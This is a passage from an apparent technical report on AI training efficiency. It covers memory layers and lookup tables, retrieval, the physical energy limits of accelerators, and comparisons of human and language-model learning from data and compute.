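Cheng and colleagues then trained mixtures of experts with and without Engram on the same 262 billion tokens, with 3.8 billion active parameters in each. The first two networks in the table have the same total size, because they removed some experts from the second to make room for Engram's lookup table.

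| Test | No lookup table | 5.7 billion parameters in the table | 18.5 billion parameters in the table |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 57.4 | 60.4 | 60.6 |
| TriviaQA | 48.8 | 50.7 | 51.8 |
| PopQA (facts of varying popularity) | 19.2 | 19.4 | 21.2 |
| BBH (reasoning) | 50.9 | 55.9 | 57.5 |

The network with the smaller table reached the first network's final loss after 46,000 steps instead of 50,000, a compute multiplier of 1.09. Reasoning improved more than direct recall. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the table saves the network the work of recognising common names and phrases. They cite a model that needed six layers to identify "Diana, Princess of Wales". With Engram, the network has more layers left for other computations.

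When the researchers switched the table off in a trained network, scores fell to 29–44% of their previous level on factual tests and to 81–93% on reading comprehension tests. They conclude that most of the factual knowledge is in the table. But the network had learned to rely on the table, so without it the network might fail to recognise a name even if the facts about that person were stored elsewhere.

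A third design tries to protect rare facts from being forgotten. *Pretraining with hierarchical memories* (2025) describes a four-level memory in which each level's parameters are active 16 times less often than those of the level above. Training therefore changes the deepest parameters rarely, and on similar documents, so other text is less likely to overwrite what they store. Performance kept improving as the researchers enlarged the memory.

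### Retrieval and what counts as knowledge

In retrieval, a program searches a collection of documents and adds relevant passages to the model's input. The 2022 study of rare facts found that retrieval made accuracy depend less on how often a fact appeared in the training text. A developer can add a new document to the collection without training the model further.

However, the model has to read the passages each time. At 2 FLOP per parameter per token, an 8-billion-parameter network uses 1.6 × 10^13 FLOP to read 1,000 tokens. About 4.5 billion such lookups would take as much compute as training on the billion facts in the first example. Retrieval is therefore best suited to facts that people seldom need, which are often the hardest for networks to learn.

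It also avoids a problem with updating a trained network. Zucchet and colleagues found that fine-tuning a network on facts about new people quickly damaged its knowledge of the earlier ones.

Memory layers and Engram tables are part of the trained network. A fact must still appear in the training text before it can enter them, so any compute they save is a gain in training efficiency. A system with retrieval can answer a question even if its network never learned the fact, which may be good enough for someone who only wants the answer. But retrieval replaces training compute with the work of storing, searching and reading documents, so comparing training compute alone would overstate the saving.

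A system that looks up every fact would also have trouble choosing what to search for. It can easily look up two composers' dates to check whether they could have met. Recognising that a patient's symptoms fit a rare disease is harder, because the system can't search for the disease by name without already having some knowledge of it. Searching by symptoms helps only if a document describes them in similar terms.

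Storing facts doesn't ensure that a model can combine them. In Chang and colleagues' experiments, training on a passage improved answers that required one of its sentences more than answers that required several. Reasoning before answering can help a model retrieve a fact it has stored but can't supply one it lacks. Li compared 30 models with and without extended reasoning and found that reasoning raised accuracy by 2.3 percentage points on average, with the largest gains on moderately obscure facts and none on the most obscure.

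## Physical limits on accelerator efficiency

Accelerators built with today's kind of transistor could probably become 150 to 300 times as energy-efficient as they are now before reaching their physical limit, though this estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of five. The minimum energy needed to erase information would allow a gain of several millionfold, but only for machines that compute in a fundamentally different way.

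### Where the energy goes

Nearly all processors use CMOS (complementary metal-oxide semiconductor) technology, in which transistors act as electrical switches. A chip uses energy to turn transistors on and off and to charge the wires that carry signals between them, and it loses energy when current leaks through transistors that are off. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) gives typical values for this energy use in femtojoules (10^-15 joules).

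| Event | Femtojoules |
|---|---|
| Leakage through one transistor in the time it takes to switch | 0.001 |
| Switching one logic gate | 0.1–100 |
| One 16-bit floating-point operation | 150 |
| Sending one bit across the chip | 600 |
| Reading one bit from main memory | 5,000 |
| Sending one bit to another chip | 1,000–10,000 |

Reading a 16-bit number from main memory takes 80,000 femtojoules, more than 500 times the energy of one operation on it. If the chip then uses the number in 1,000 operations, as it can in pretraining, the read adds only 80 femtojoules to each.

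Each transistor leaks a tiny amount of power continuously. If the 80 billion transistors in an H100 were of an older type, leakage would waste about 520 watts, compared with the chip's total draw of 700 watts. Newer transistors with a fin-shaped channel reduce this to about a hundredth of a watt, so Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu left leakage out of their model.

### The estimate for CMOS

The model adds the energy for transistors to the energy for wires:

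E = Q × n + c × L × w × V²

E is the energy per 4-bit operation, Q the energy per transistor switch and n the number of switches. In the second term, c is the capacitance per metre of wire (the charge stored per volt), L the average wire length, w the number of wires charged and V the voltage. The table gives the ranges that Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu considered possible for a fully optimised chip.

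| Input | Most efficient | Least efficient |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch | 3 × 10^-20 J | 10^-18 J |
| Switches per operation | 30 | 3,000 |
| Capacitance per metre | 2 × 10^-11 F | 2 × 10^-10 F |
| Average wire length | 12.5 nm | 190 nm |
| Wires per operation | 30 | 3,000 |
| Voltage | 0.1 V | 0.6 V |

The minimum of 30 switches comes from a circuit that multiplies two 4-bit integers. It needs about 300 transistors, of which roughly a tenth switch in a typical operation. Real chips also need control logic, which could raise the number tenfold, and more of their transistors may switch. The least efficient value for capacitance is today's value, which has barely changed since 2007.

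At the middle of each range (on a logarithmic scale), transistors and wires use about the same energy, and their combined use allows 9 × 10^15 operations per joule. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu drew many random combinations from the ranges and got a geometric mean of 4.7 × 10^15. Their mean is lower because the two energies often differ in a random draw, and the larger one then makes up most of the total. The standard deviation is 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five in either direction.

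To compare this limit with the H100's 16-bit efficiency, the paper assumes that the energy for a multiplication grows with the square of the number of bits, as in long multiplication, where every digit of one number is multiplied by every digit of the other. A 16-bit operation then takes 16 times as much energy as a 4-bit one, so the limit is 2.9 × 10^14 16-bit operations per joule. The H100 performs 1.4 × 10^12 per joule, about 207 times fewer. Epoch AI's summary of the paper gives a range of 50 to 1,000 for this factor.

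Rubin, Nvidia's newest accelerator, performs 35,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second without sparsity, according to Nvidia's specifications. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct* gives its power as 2,300 watts. How much more efficient accelerators can become before reaching physical limits depends on the number format.

| Format | Estimated limit (operations per joule) | Rubin | Remaining factor |
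|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 2.9 × 10^14 | 1.7 × 10^12 | 170 |
| 8-bit | 1.2 × 10^15 | 7.6 × 10^12 | 150 |
| 4-bit | 4.7 × 10^15 | 1.5 × 10^13 | 310 |

Rubin is only about 1.2 times as efficient as the H100 at 16 bits, so most of the recent gain has come from narrower formats. Dividing the 4-bit limit by the H100's 16-bit efficiency would give a factor of more than 3,000, but most of it would be spurious because the formats differ. At the past improvement rate of 30% to 40% a year, a 170-fold gain would take 15 to 20 years. Peak efficiency also excludes the energy wasted in real training runs. Training Apertus 70B averaged 3.7 × 10^11 FLOP per joule, about 1/800 of the 16-bit limit.

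Frank and Edwards (2023) calculate in *Limits of CMOS and Prospects for Adiabatic/Reversible CMOS* that the energy needed to switch a logic gate can fall only about twofold on the industry's roadmap to 2037, and perhaps another fourfold before random thermal motion makes circuits unreliable.

The two estimates conflict less than they seem to, because Frank and Edwards count energy per gate, while Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu count energy per operation, and designers can also reduce the number of gates an operation uses. An H100 has about 148,000 transistors for each 16-bit operation it completes in a clock cycle, while a bare multiplier needs about 4,800. Even if only a third of the chip's transistors serve 16-bit arithmetic, that is still about ten times as many as the multiplier needs. Making gates eight times as efficient and using a tenth as many transistors per operation would improve efficiency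 by a factor of 80, within the range of 50 to 1,000. Design has produced gains at least this large before. By Frank and Edwards's figures, the leading American supercomputer of 2022 did about 40,000 times as much computation per joule as that of 1997, and better devices and better system design each contributed a factor of about 200.

### Landauer's limit

A more basic limit applies to any machine that erases information. Suppose a memory cell is equally likely to hold 0 or 1, and a circuit sets it to 0 either way. Two possible states of the cell have become one. By the second law of thermodynamics, the total number of possible microscopic states can't shrink, so the surroundings have to make up the difference. Their entropy rises by at least k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant, and at temperature T this requires heat of at least

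E = kT ln 2

At 300 kelvin, roughly room temperature, the minimum energy E needed to erase one bit is 1.38 × 10^-23 × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10^-21 joules. One joule is therefore enough to erase a little over 3 × 10^20 bits. Moving a bit or flipping it from 0 to 1 erases nothing, so this minimum doesn't apply to those operations.

*How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), which its publisher Forethought calls a rough research note, converts this limit into FLOP per joule. An 8-bit operation takes in two 8-bit numbers and produces one, so it loses 8 bits, which Forethought rounds up to 10 to allow for intermediate steps. The limit is then 3 × 10^19 FLOP per joule, 6.5 orders of magnitude above the figure of about 10^13 for current chips.

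Ten erasures is a reasonable count if only the inputs and the output matter. The essay *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* similarly allows fewer than 16 for an 8-bit multiplication. But an ordinary multiplier also overwrites its internal signals with each new operation. An 8-bit multiplier has four times as many gates as a 4-bit one, so the minimum of 30 switches for 4 bits becomes about 120. At one erasure per switch, the limit falls to 2.5 × 10^18. To get close to ten erasures, a circuit would have to clear its intermediate results by reversing the steps that produced them. Forethought presents its figure as a limit for non-reversible computing, but a machine would have to be largely reversible to reach it.

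Ordinary circuits also need more than the minimum energy per switch. If a barrier of only kT ln 2 separated 0 from 1, thermal motion would keep flipping the bit. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that reliable storage takes 10 to 100 times as much. The essay points out that a circuit could recover this extra energy instead of turning it into heat. In a reply, Jacob Cannell, whose work the essay criticises, notes that conventional computers lose all of it.

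| Assumption | 8-bit operations per joule | Room above Rubin |
|---|---|---|
| 10 erasures | 3 × 10^19 | 4 million |
| 120 erasures | 2.5 × 10^18 | 330,000 |
| 120 switches, each with 10–100 times the minimum energy | 2.5 × 10^16 to 2.5 × 10^17 | 3,300–33,000 |
| CMOS estimate, including wires and control logic | 1.2 × 10^15 | 150 |

Forethought's headroom of 6.5 orders of magnitude therefore shrinks to between 3.5 and 4.5 for conventional logic, even before counting any energy for wires.

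### The dispute over wires

Cannell argued in *Brain Efficiency* that wires set a practical limit much closer to existing hardware. Cannell modelled a wire as a chain of tiles, each about a nanometre long. Each tile copies the bit from the previous one and loses 0.1 to 1 electronvolt (1 electronvolt is 1.6 × 10^-19 joules), which is Landauer's minimum plus an allowance for reliability. Moving a bit then takes roughly 10 to 100 femtojoules per millimetre, about as much as in real chips. Cannell concluded that the graphics processors of 2021 were one or two orders of magnitude from their practical limit, and probably closer to one.

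Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training, rejects the tile model in *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses*. When a circuit raises the voltage at one end of a wire a tenth of a millimetre long, the voltage rises almost simultaneously along the whole wire. The signal doesn't have to overwrite an old bit in each part of the wire, so Landauer's argument doesn't apply. Energy is lost in charging the wire, and the loss grows with the square of the voltage. Ordinary transistors need about 500 millivolts to switch reliably, but Byrnes calculates that a signal of about 0.7 millivolts would stand out from the noise in a wire. Chips use the higher voltage in their wires too, so the wires lose several hundred thousand times as much energy as they would at 0.7 millivolts.

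Cannell's figure matches real chips, but this is not evidence for the tile model, because the ordinary formula, cV², matches them too. At today's capacitance of 2 picofarads per centimetre and 0.7 volts, it gives 98 femtojoules per millimetre.

*Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* reports on a contest to check Cannell's claims. One of the winners gave a counterexample in which a 100-metre coaxial cable carrying a one-watt signal at 5 gigahertz loses 0.906 watts as heat and could in theory transmit 160 billion bits per second. That is a loss of about 0.06 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, less than a hundredth of Cannell's lower figure. The contest's organiser, a self-described layman who had given a talk on Cannell's view, came to think the tile model was probably invalid.

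However, a cable like that is far too thick for a chip, and Cannell replied to critics that the limit was meant only for conventional computers. In experiments with small circuits made of ordinary transistors, the most efficient voltage was around 0.2 volts, because leakage outweighs the savings below that. Going from 0.7 to 0.2 volts would cut wire losses about twelvefold. Some engineers think practical chips need at least 0.5 volts, which would cut losses only by half. If they are right, most further savings would have to come from shorter wires and fewer signals, and Cannell's estimate of one to two orders of magnitude could be about right even though the physics behind it is wrong.

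A different kind of switch would remove this constraint. Byrnes describes tiny mechanical switches that could respond to a much lower voltage because each switch's moving part could carry the charge of many electrons. Another idea is to put a tiny voltage converter in front of each transistor. Researchers have demonstrated some of these devices in the laboratory, but Byrnes doesn't expect them in commercial chips soon.

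### Analogue and in-memory computing

In-memory computing avoids much of the energy used to move data by doing arithmetic where the parameters are stored. In one analogue version, each parameter is the conductance of a device, and the input is a voltage across it. The current through the device is the product of the two, and the currents from many devices add up on a shared wire. The CMOS estimate excludes both analogue and in-memory designs, so these designs could in principle exceed it.

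Precision is the main difficulty for analogue hardware. An analogue signal consists of many charge carriers, such as electrons, and random variation in their number makes its value less precise. Halving the relative error takes four times as many carriers, so each extra bit of precision requires about four times as much energy. Cannell estimates that an 8-bit multiplication needs about 100,000 carriers at 0.1 electronvolts each. That allows 6 × 10^14 multiplications per joule, about half the digital CMOS estimate. At 4 bits, the same rule gives about 400 carriers and 1.6 × 10^17 multiplications per joule, more than thirty times the digital estimate, though this figure leaves out the energy used by wires and by the circuits that convert between analogue and digital signals.

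Analogue hardware therefore has its largest advantage at low precision, where training is hardest. Even digital 4-bit training needs some layers at higher precision, and an in-memory device also has to change its stored parameters accurately at every training step. Running a trained network is easier because its parameters stay fixed. These figures are calculations for single multiplications, so they don't show that an analogue machine could pretrain a language model more efficiently.

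### Reversible computing

Reversible computing tries to recover the energy in a circuit instead of turning it into heat. When a chip suddenly connects a wire to a fixed voltage, half the energy from the supply becomes heat. A gradual rise in voltage wastes less. If the wire has total capacitance C and the charging path has resistance R, raising the voltage steadily over a time t that is much longer than RC loses about

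(RC/t) × CV²

compared with ½CV² for a sudden switch. Charging half as fast therefore wastes half as much energy, down to a floor set by leakage. A resonant circuit can then take the charge back and use it again. The logic has to keep enough information to run backwards, since erasing it would bring back Landauer's cost.

Frank and Edwards's preliminary analysis suggests that this method, called adiabatic switching, could make basic CMOS circuit operations up to about 400 times as efficient as in conventional circuits. The benefit is largest when chips run slowly and at very low power, so a developer would need many more chips to train a model in the same time. The results come from device models and simulations of simple circuits, including shift registers, which only pass bits along. Sandia National Laboratories, where Frank works, sent a test chip design for manufacture in 2020, but neither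 that design nor the simulations involved training a neural network.

### Price and total compute

A limit on operations per joule affects the price of computing only through the electricity bill, which is still a small part of the total. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu consider an H100 that cost $30,000 in 2023 and runs at 700 watts for five years. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, its electricity costs about $3,000. If the chip's price fell tenfold, the total cost would fall from $33,000 to $6,000, even with no improvement in energy efficiency.

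Electricity would eventually set a very low minimum price for computing. At the estimated 16-bit limit, the training compute of Apertus 70B would take about 6,400 kilowatt-hours, which would cost $640 at the same rate. Its actual training used 5 gigawatt-hours, or $500,000 of electricity. The price of computing could stop falling long before chips reach the energy limit, for instance if smaller transistors became too expensive to make.

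The limit on efficiency does not cap total compute, because developers can spread the work over more chips and use more power. Cooling does restrict what a single chip can do. Frank and Edwards calculate that, on the industry roadmap, a 700-watt processor would have to dissipate 5,600 watts by 2037 to make full use of its denser circuits. But companies are already building much larger sites. The record power capacity of a single data centre has doubled every 10 months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*.

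Energy supply sets only a distant limit on computing. The world's primary energy use in 2021, about 5 × 10^20 joules, would allow roughly 10^35 16-bit operations at the estimated CMOS efficiency limit, about ten billion times the training compute of GPT-4. Forethought estimates that AI chips use 0.1% to 0.3% of the world's electricity. It suggests that their share could grow a hundredfold and that solar power on Earth could expand energy supply about 3,000-fold, which together would allow 300,000 times as much computing even without more efficient chips.

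## Comparisons with the amount of language people learn from

A person hears and reads about 200 million words while growing up. Current language models train on tens of trillions of tokens or more, roughly fifty thousand to a million times as much. Many researchers take this as evidence that far more efficient learning is possible. But one model stores information about many more subjects than one person does. Dividing the amount of language each learns from by the amount of information each stores can shrink the gap by a factor of about a thousand, though this correction is very uncertain.

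### Counting the words

Dwarkesh Patel, in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, assumes that people hear and see about 2,000 words an hour. With 16 waking hours a day for 18 years, that makes

2,000 × 16 × 365 × 18 ≈ 210 million words

A word is about 1.3 tokens, but the ratios below count a token as a word because the difference is too small to matter here. Patel estimates that frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, and calls this close to a million times the amount of language a person learns from. If a person learns from 200 million words, a factor of a million requires 200 trillion tokens. Most leading companies keep their figures secret, but DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash trained on 45 trillion tokens, which is 225,000 times the figure for a person.

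*Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (Frank, 2023) gives a range for how much language people learn from. Frank, a cognitive scientist at Stanford (not the chip researcher of the same name), puts the rough upper limit on the speech around a child at a million words a month. Children who hear little speech get about a tenth of that. The highest estimate adds reading two or three books a week for 10 to 15 years.

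| Learner | Words | Chinchilla's text (about 1 trillion tokens) | V4.1-Flash's text (45 trillion tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age 5, little speech | 6 million | 170,000 times as much | 7.5 million times |
| Age 5, much speech | 60 million | 17,000 | 750,000 |
| Age 20, little speech, no reading | 30 million | 33,000 | 1.5 million |
| Age 20, much speech, no reading | 200 million | 5,000 | 225,000 |
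| Age 20, much speech and many books | 400 million | 2,500 | 110,000 |

Frank compared people's language input with that of Chinchilla and GPT-3, and concluded that the gap was four or five orders of magnitude for children and at least three for the most literate adults. According to the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics' *Brains over Bots*, a person who learned language at ChatGPT's rate would take 92,000 years. A person taking in a million words a month would get through 1.1 trillion words in that time, about the size of Chinchilla's training text. At that rate, V4.1-Flash's text would take almost four million years.

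The last column is 45 times the one before it only because developers now use more text. V4.1-Flash almost certainly matched Chinchilla long before its training ended. These ratios therefore measure how much text developers choose to use, which may be far more than a model needs to reach any particular human ability.

### The same amount of text

Comparing the two learners after the same amount of language is a better test of efficiency. *Even Babies Are Still Way Better at Learning Than AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) summarises an August 2026 report in *MIT Technology Review*, for which Frank gave an interview. Toddlers start to produce recognisable sentences after about 10 to 30 million words, which they reach between 10 and 30 months of age at a million words a month. Frank calls GPT-2 trained on 30 million words "a nonsense generator".

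The size of the gap depends on the ability. The BabyLM challenge showed that models can learn a good deal of grammar from 100 million words. A person hears that many by age eight at Frank's upper rate, or by age 83 at the lower one. Even GPT-2 seems to predict the next token better than people do, as the essayist Gwern notes in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*. OpenAI trained it on about fifty times as much language as a person hears and reads while growing up.

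Unequal tests may also exaggerate the gap. Researchers usually give children simple tasks with plenty of help but test models on difficult reasoning. Frank expects a gap to remain even with equal tests, because adults could pass most of the tests that models took in 2023 despite having encountered only a tiny fraction as much text as the models.

### What the senses add

Children also see, touch and move, and this input is very large when measured in bits. Researchers who recorded from guinea-pig retinas estimated that a human retina sends the brain about 10 million bits a second. Over 18 years, or 3.8 × 10^8 waking seconds, that makes 3.8 × 10^15 bits, counting only one eye because the other sees almost the same scene. V4.1-Flash's training text contains about 1.8 × 10^14 bits, if a token carries 4 bits on average. By this measure, a young adult has received about twenty times as much data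 as the model, so people aren't especially sample-efficient.

Gwern finds this unconvincing because most of what people see is repetition. Someone who stares at a computer screen for an hour receives tens of billions of bits but very little new information. Image models can represent a picture with a few hundred or a few thousand tokens. If a person saw one new picture a second, at 250 tokens each, the total by age 18 would be about 10^11 tokens. Patel similarly estimates tens to hundreds of billions of tokens for all the senses together. By these estimates, the model has about 450 times as much data as the person.

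People who are blind from birth provide better evidence than either count. They reach normal intelligence without vision, which supplies more than 99% of the bits that reach the brain from the senses. This suggests that those bits aren't what makes human learning efficient. Patel adds that deaf people who communicate only by signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million words and still become fully capable adults. Gwern, who is more cautious, thinks deaf and blind people do much worse on language tasks, while their fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, often remains normal. Touch and one other sense may be enough to teach a child how objects behave, so some sensory experience could be essential even though most of it is dispensable.

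Frank suggests that the senses play a narrower role, connecting words with things. A child who sees a zebra while someone says the word can attach the name to the animal straight away, while a model trained only on text has to work out what a zebra is from the words that appear around its name. This could save children many examples of everyday words, but it helps much less with broad knowledge, which includes facts that can't be learned by looking, such as the date of a treaty. According to Gwern, training models on images as well as text also hasn't greatly changed how fast they improve with more data.

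### What evolution could have supplied

Some people regard the hundreds of millions of years of evolution that shaped the brain as the human equivalent of pretraining. Patel replies that the genome is too small to store trained parameters. He gives its size as 3 gigabytes, which counts one byte for each of its roughly 3 billion letters. But each letter is one of four and carries only 2 bits, so the genome holds at most 6 × 10^9 bits, or 750 megabytes, which strengthens his argument. The brain has around 10^14 synapses, the connections between nerve cells, so the genome has less than one bit for every 16,000 synapses.

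Parents can't pass on a full set of connection strengths, but they could still pass on a lot of general structure. The code for training a language model can fit in a few hundred lines, and 6 × 10^9 bits can hold far more than that. Patel thinks evolution probably found good settings for learning and good objectives, meaning the signals the brain learns to predict or seek out. Frank cites a theory that infants are born with "core knowledge" of objects, agents and events. Joshua Tenenbaum, in MIT's *What children can teach us about building better AI*, similarly holds that people start out intelligent at simple things and build on that.

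Inherited brain structure does not include facts such as the capital of Mongolia, because evolution works over thousands of generations and most of what an encyclopedia contains is too recent or too obscure to have affected anyone's survival. A well-designed brain might let a person learn a fact after hearing it once or twice instead of a hundred times, but the person still has to hear it.

### What people expect from a new task

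Adults have years of experience to draw on when they try something new. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much this helps. They built a simple computer game in which the player must fetch a key and reach a door while avoiding spikes and an enemy, and gave players no instructions. They then made versions that looked different but had the same layout and shortest route. In one version they changed how the ladders worked instead. A different group of 120 people played each version.

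| Version | Average minutes | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 |
| Objects drawn as plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Background looks like ladders and platforms | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Misleading pictures (an enemy drawn as a coin) | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| As with the confusing background, but every platform looks different | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| Objects hidden among decoy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 |
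| All visual cues about objects hidden | 20 | 40 |

With all the cues hidden, people took eleven times as long and moved around almost at random. So many gave up that the researchers more than doubled the pay. Some players said they could finish only by memorising the route. The experiment did not remove all their prior knowledge, since players still knew that objects fall and that the left arrow key moves a character left.

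A learning program started without such expectations. On a smaller game, it needed about 4 million key presses with either ordinary or uninformative pictures, while people needed about 3,000 with ordinary pictures and 6,500 with uninformative ones. Hiding the cues reduced people's advantage from roughly 1,300-fold to 600-fold. The larger game was too hard for the program, but even if people had slowed down elevenfold on the smaller one, they would have needed about a hundred times fewer key presses than the program.

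Newer programs have closed much of that remaining gap. EfficientZero V2, from 2024, learns to predict how a game will respond and uses those predictions to plan its moves. After about two hours of play per game, it beat the human reference score on 15 of 26 Atari games. It did badly on several games that require long exploration, where people benefit from already knowing what keys and ladders are for. It also uses extra compute on each move, so part of its saving in experience comes from using more FLOP.

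### Learning each new skill

Prior knowledge may not explain the whole gap. Pretrained language models also have prior knowledge, learned from trillions of tokens, but Patel argues that they don't pick up new skills as easily as educated adults do. For each skill, such as converting old documents into polished Word files, AI companies pay at least hundreds of experts to write examples and marking guides. An educated person needs far fewer teachers to learn another programming language. During reinforcement learning, a model may make hundreds or thousands of attempts at one task, while a student might practise a textbook problem once or twice.

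Patel makes the same point about driving. Teenagers learn to drive in about 20 hours. He estimates that they need three to four orders of magnitude less data than Waymo and Tesla have used, even counting their 16 years of physical experience. But this comparison partly reflects hardware limits, because self-driving networks have to fit on a computer in the car, and small networks need more data to reach the same performance.

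Pretrained models can learn from very few examples through in-context learning, which uses material supplied in the conversation. Given the documentation of an unfamiliar programming tool, a model can often use the tool at once, and Gwern cites an experiment on learning to translate an unknown language from a single grammar book. In-context learning leaves the model's parameters unchanged, so someone has to supply the material again in each new conversation. Developers need many examples mainly when they want to make a lasting change to the parameters.

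Patel's evidence concerns how many examples AI companies buy, so it is less clear how many they need. As Patel points out, a company can spread the cost of training over billions of sessions. It therefore has little reason to look for the smallest set of examples that would work. His examples are strong evidence that current training is wasteful, but weaker evidence about how much of that waste is unavoidable.

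### Choosing what to learn

Children control much of what they experience. In Lancaster University's *Why toddlers are better than AI at learning language*, the psychologist Caroline Rowland describes how they crawl towards new toys and point at things that interest them. Adults respond, often in short, simple sentences. Frank lists such exchanges as another possible reason children need fewer words than language models, which can't ask anyone questions during pretraining.

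In theory, a learner that chooses its own examples can need far less data. Suppose a learner has to find the point between 0 and 1 where the right answer switches from "no" to "yes", to within a millionth. If it picks each test point, it can halve the remaining range with every test, so 20 tests are enough, because 2^20 is about a million. If the examples are placed randomly, it needs on the order of a million before some fall close enough to the switch on both sides.

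Gwern accepts that this kind of saving could explain the entire gap, but doubts that children choose so well. They watch the same video hundreds of times and often explore a new game more or less at random, while an adult would be more systematic. BabyLM entrants who sorted the training text from easy to hard also gained little, though sorting text is a much weaker form of choice than asking a question.

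Choosing what to learn probably matters less for broad knowledge than for skills. The halving trick works because each answer rules out half of the remaining possibilities. Knowing one fact doesn't help with an unrelated one, so someone who wants to know the capitals of 200 countries has to hear 200 answers, however good the questions are. A curious learner can still skip what is useless or already familiar. Developers get some of this benefit by filtering training text, but they choose the text for the whole run before training starts, while a child can respond to a particular gap in what they know.

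### Dividing by what each learner stores

No adult can answer questions in as many fields as a current language model, so part of the difference in how much text people and models learn from may reflect a difference in knowledge. Correcting for this requires an estimate of how much a person remembers. In *How Much Do People Remember?*, Landauer (1986) estimated this from the rates at which people add information to long-term memory and lose it, and from how much information they need for tasks that rely on memory. The estimates came to around 10^9 bits, or 125 megabytes.

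A network can store about 2 bits of factual information per parameter, as Allen-Zhu and Li found with invented biographies. A model with a trillion parameters could therefore hold 2 × 10^12 bits, 2,000 times as much as Landauer's adult. Now divide each learner's text by the amount stored:

- person: 2 × 10^8 words ÷ 10^9 bits = 0.2 words per bit
- model: 4.5 × 10^13 tokens ÷ (2 × 10^12) bits = 22.5 tokens per bit

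The model uses 225,000 times as much text as a person in total, but only about 110 times as much per stored bit. Measuring per stored bit therefore shrinks the gap by a factor of about 2,000, which would reduce Patel's factor of a million to 500.

This is only an illustration, because it compares the contents of a person's memory with the capacity of a network, and a real model may store far less than its capacity. The table starts from the same 225,000-fold gap and changes only what counts as stored knowledge.

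| What counts | Person (bits) | Model (bits) | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person's memories, model's full capacity | 10^9 | 2 × 10^12 | 110 |
| Person's memories, facts the model's text could teach at 100 mentions each | 10^9 | 2.4 × 10^11 | 940 |
| Person's memories, model that knows English Wikipedia and textbooks | 10^9 | 1.4 × 10^10 | 16,000 |
| Capacity of both, at 2 bits per synapse or parameter | 2 × 10^14 | 2 × 10^12 | 22 million |

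The second row uses the figures from the earlier example of a billion facts, which were 15 tokens per mention and 8 bits per fact. With 100 mentions per fact, storing one bit takes almost 190 tokens, so 45 trillion tokens are too few to fill a trillion parameters. The third row uses Allen-Zhu and Li's upper estimate of the information in those sources. A leading model must have stored much that isn't in them, but it also gets many obscure facts wrong.

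Correcting the last row would instead make people look even more efficient. That row assumes 10^14 synapses, the middle of the 10^13 to 10^15 range in Ralph Merkle's *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?*. Merkle prefers Landauer's approach to counting synapses because the brain is highly redundant, and a large number of synapses doesn't show that all of them add to memory. Landauer also distinguished what people remember from their underlying capacities, as in the title of his 1988 follow-up, *An Estimate of How Much People Remember, Not of Underlying Cognitive Capacities*. The first three rows are therefore more useful, but they still differ by a factor of about 150.

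Dividing by stored bits also assumes that text only teaches facts, but models evidently need a lot of text to learn to use language and to reason, however many facts they store. GPT-2 offers a rough check on this. Its 1.5 billion parameters could hold about 3 × 10^9 bits, not far from an adult's memory, and its training text was fifty times a person's. If extra facts explained the rest of the gap, GPT-2 should be nearly as capable as an adult, but Karpathy's comparison with a kindergartener seems more accurate.

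Other errors would make the estimate of the remaining gap too high. Adults remember faces and places that nobody described to them, so some of Landauer's 10^9 bits didn't come from words. If only a tenth came from words, people would need 2 words per bit, and the gap would fall from 110 to 11. A model that stores more than any person also has to learn rarer facts, which take more text to find than common ones.

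### More knowledge in fewer connections

Gwern quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who used the same difference in knowledge to argue that GPT-4 may have "a much better learning algorithm than us". The brain has about 100 trillion connections, and the language models of 2023 had perhaps a hundredth as many, yet they stored far more facts than any one person.

On the figures above, a network can hold 2 bits per parameter, 200,000 times as much as the roughly 0.00001 bits per synapse of an adult's memories. People can still be much more data-efficient, even though networks are more parameter-efficient. A network reaches this density by training on each fact many times, while people rarely hear the same fact a hundred times before they remember it.

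Spare connections may help make people good learners. Landauer speculated that people retrieve facts so flexibly and creatively because the brain has far more capacity than its memories require. But under the Chinchilla formula, even unlimited parameters reduce the text needed only about seven- or eightfold, so if the brain followed the same scaling law, its size would explain only a small part of its advantage.

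If people are on a different scaling curve, as Patel concludes, nobody has yet identified the learning rule behind it. Since Donald Hebb in 1949, neuroscientists and AI researchers have proposed many rules that neurons could follow, but according to Gwern none has outperformed backpropagation, the standard method of working backwards through a network to correct its parameters. Human brains also look much like enlarged versions of other primates' brains, which makes a unique human learning rule less likely. However, researchers designed the proposed rules to respect the limits of living tissue, such as the lack of a central signal that determines how every connection changes. Accelerators have no such limits, so the failure of these rules to outperform backpropagation is only weak evidence about other learning rules that developers could run on accelerators.

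## Comparisons with the compute and energy of the human brain

A computer that performs 10^15 FLOP per second is probably fast enough to do what a human brain does, given the right program. In about 30 years, it would perform 10^24 FLOP. The largest training run with a well-documented estimate used about 500 times as much, though some capable open models used less than ten times as much. These ratios are rough because plausible estimates of the brain's speed differ by a factor of at least ten thousand.

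### Counting synapses and spikes

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts on the brain's computing power and published the results in 2020. Open Philanthropy's *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* summarizes them. Carlsmith asked how many FLOP per second would be enough to perform any mental task that people can, which could be much more than the minimum needed. Similarly, a bridge made of 100,000 bricks shows that 100,000 are enough, but a better design might need fewer.

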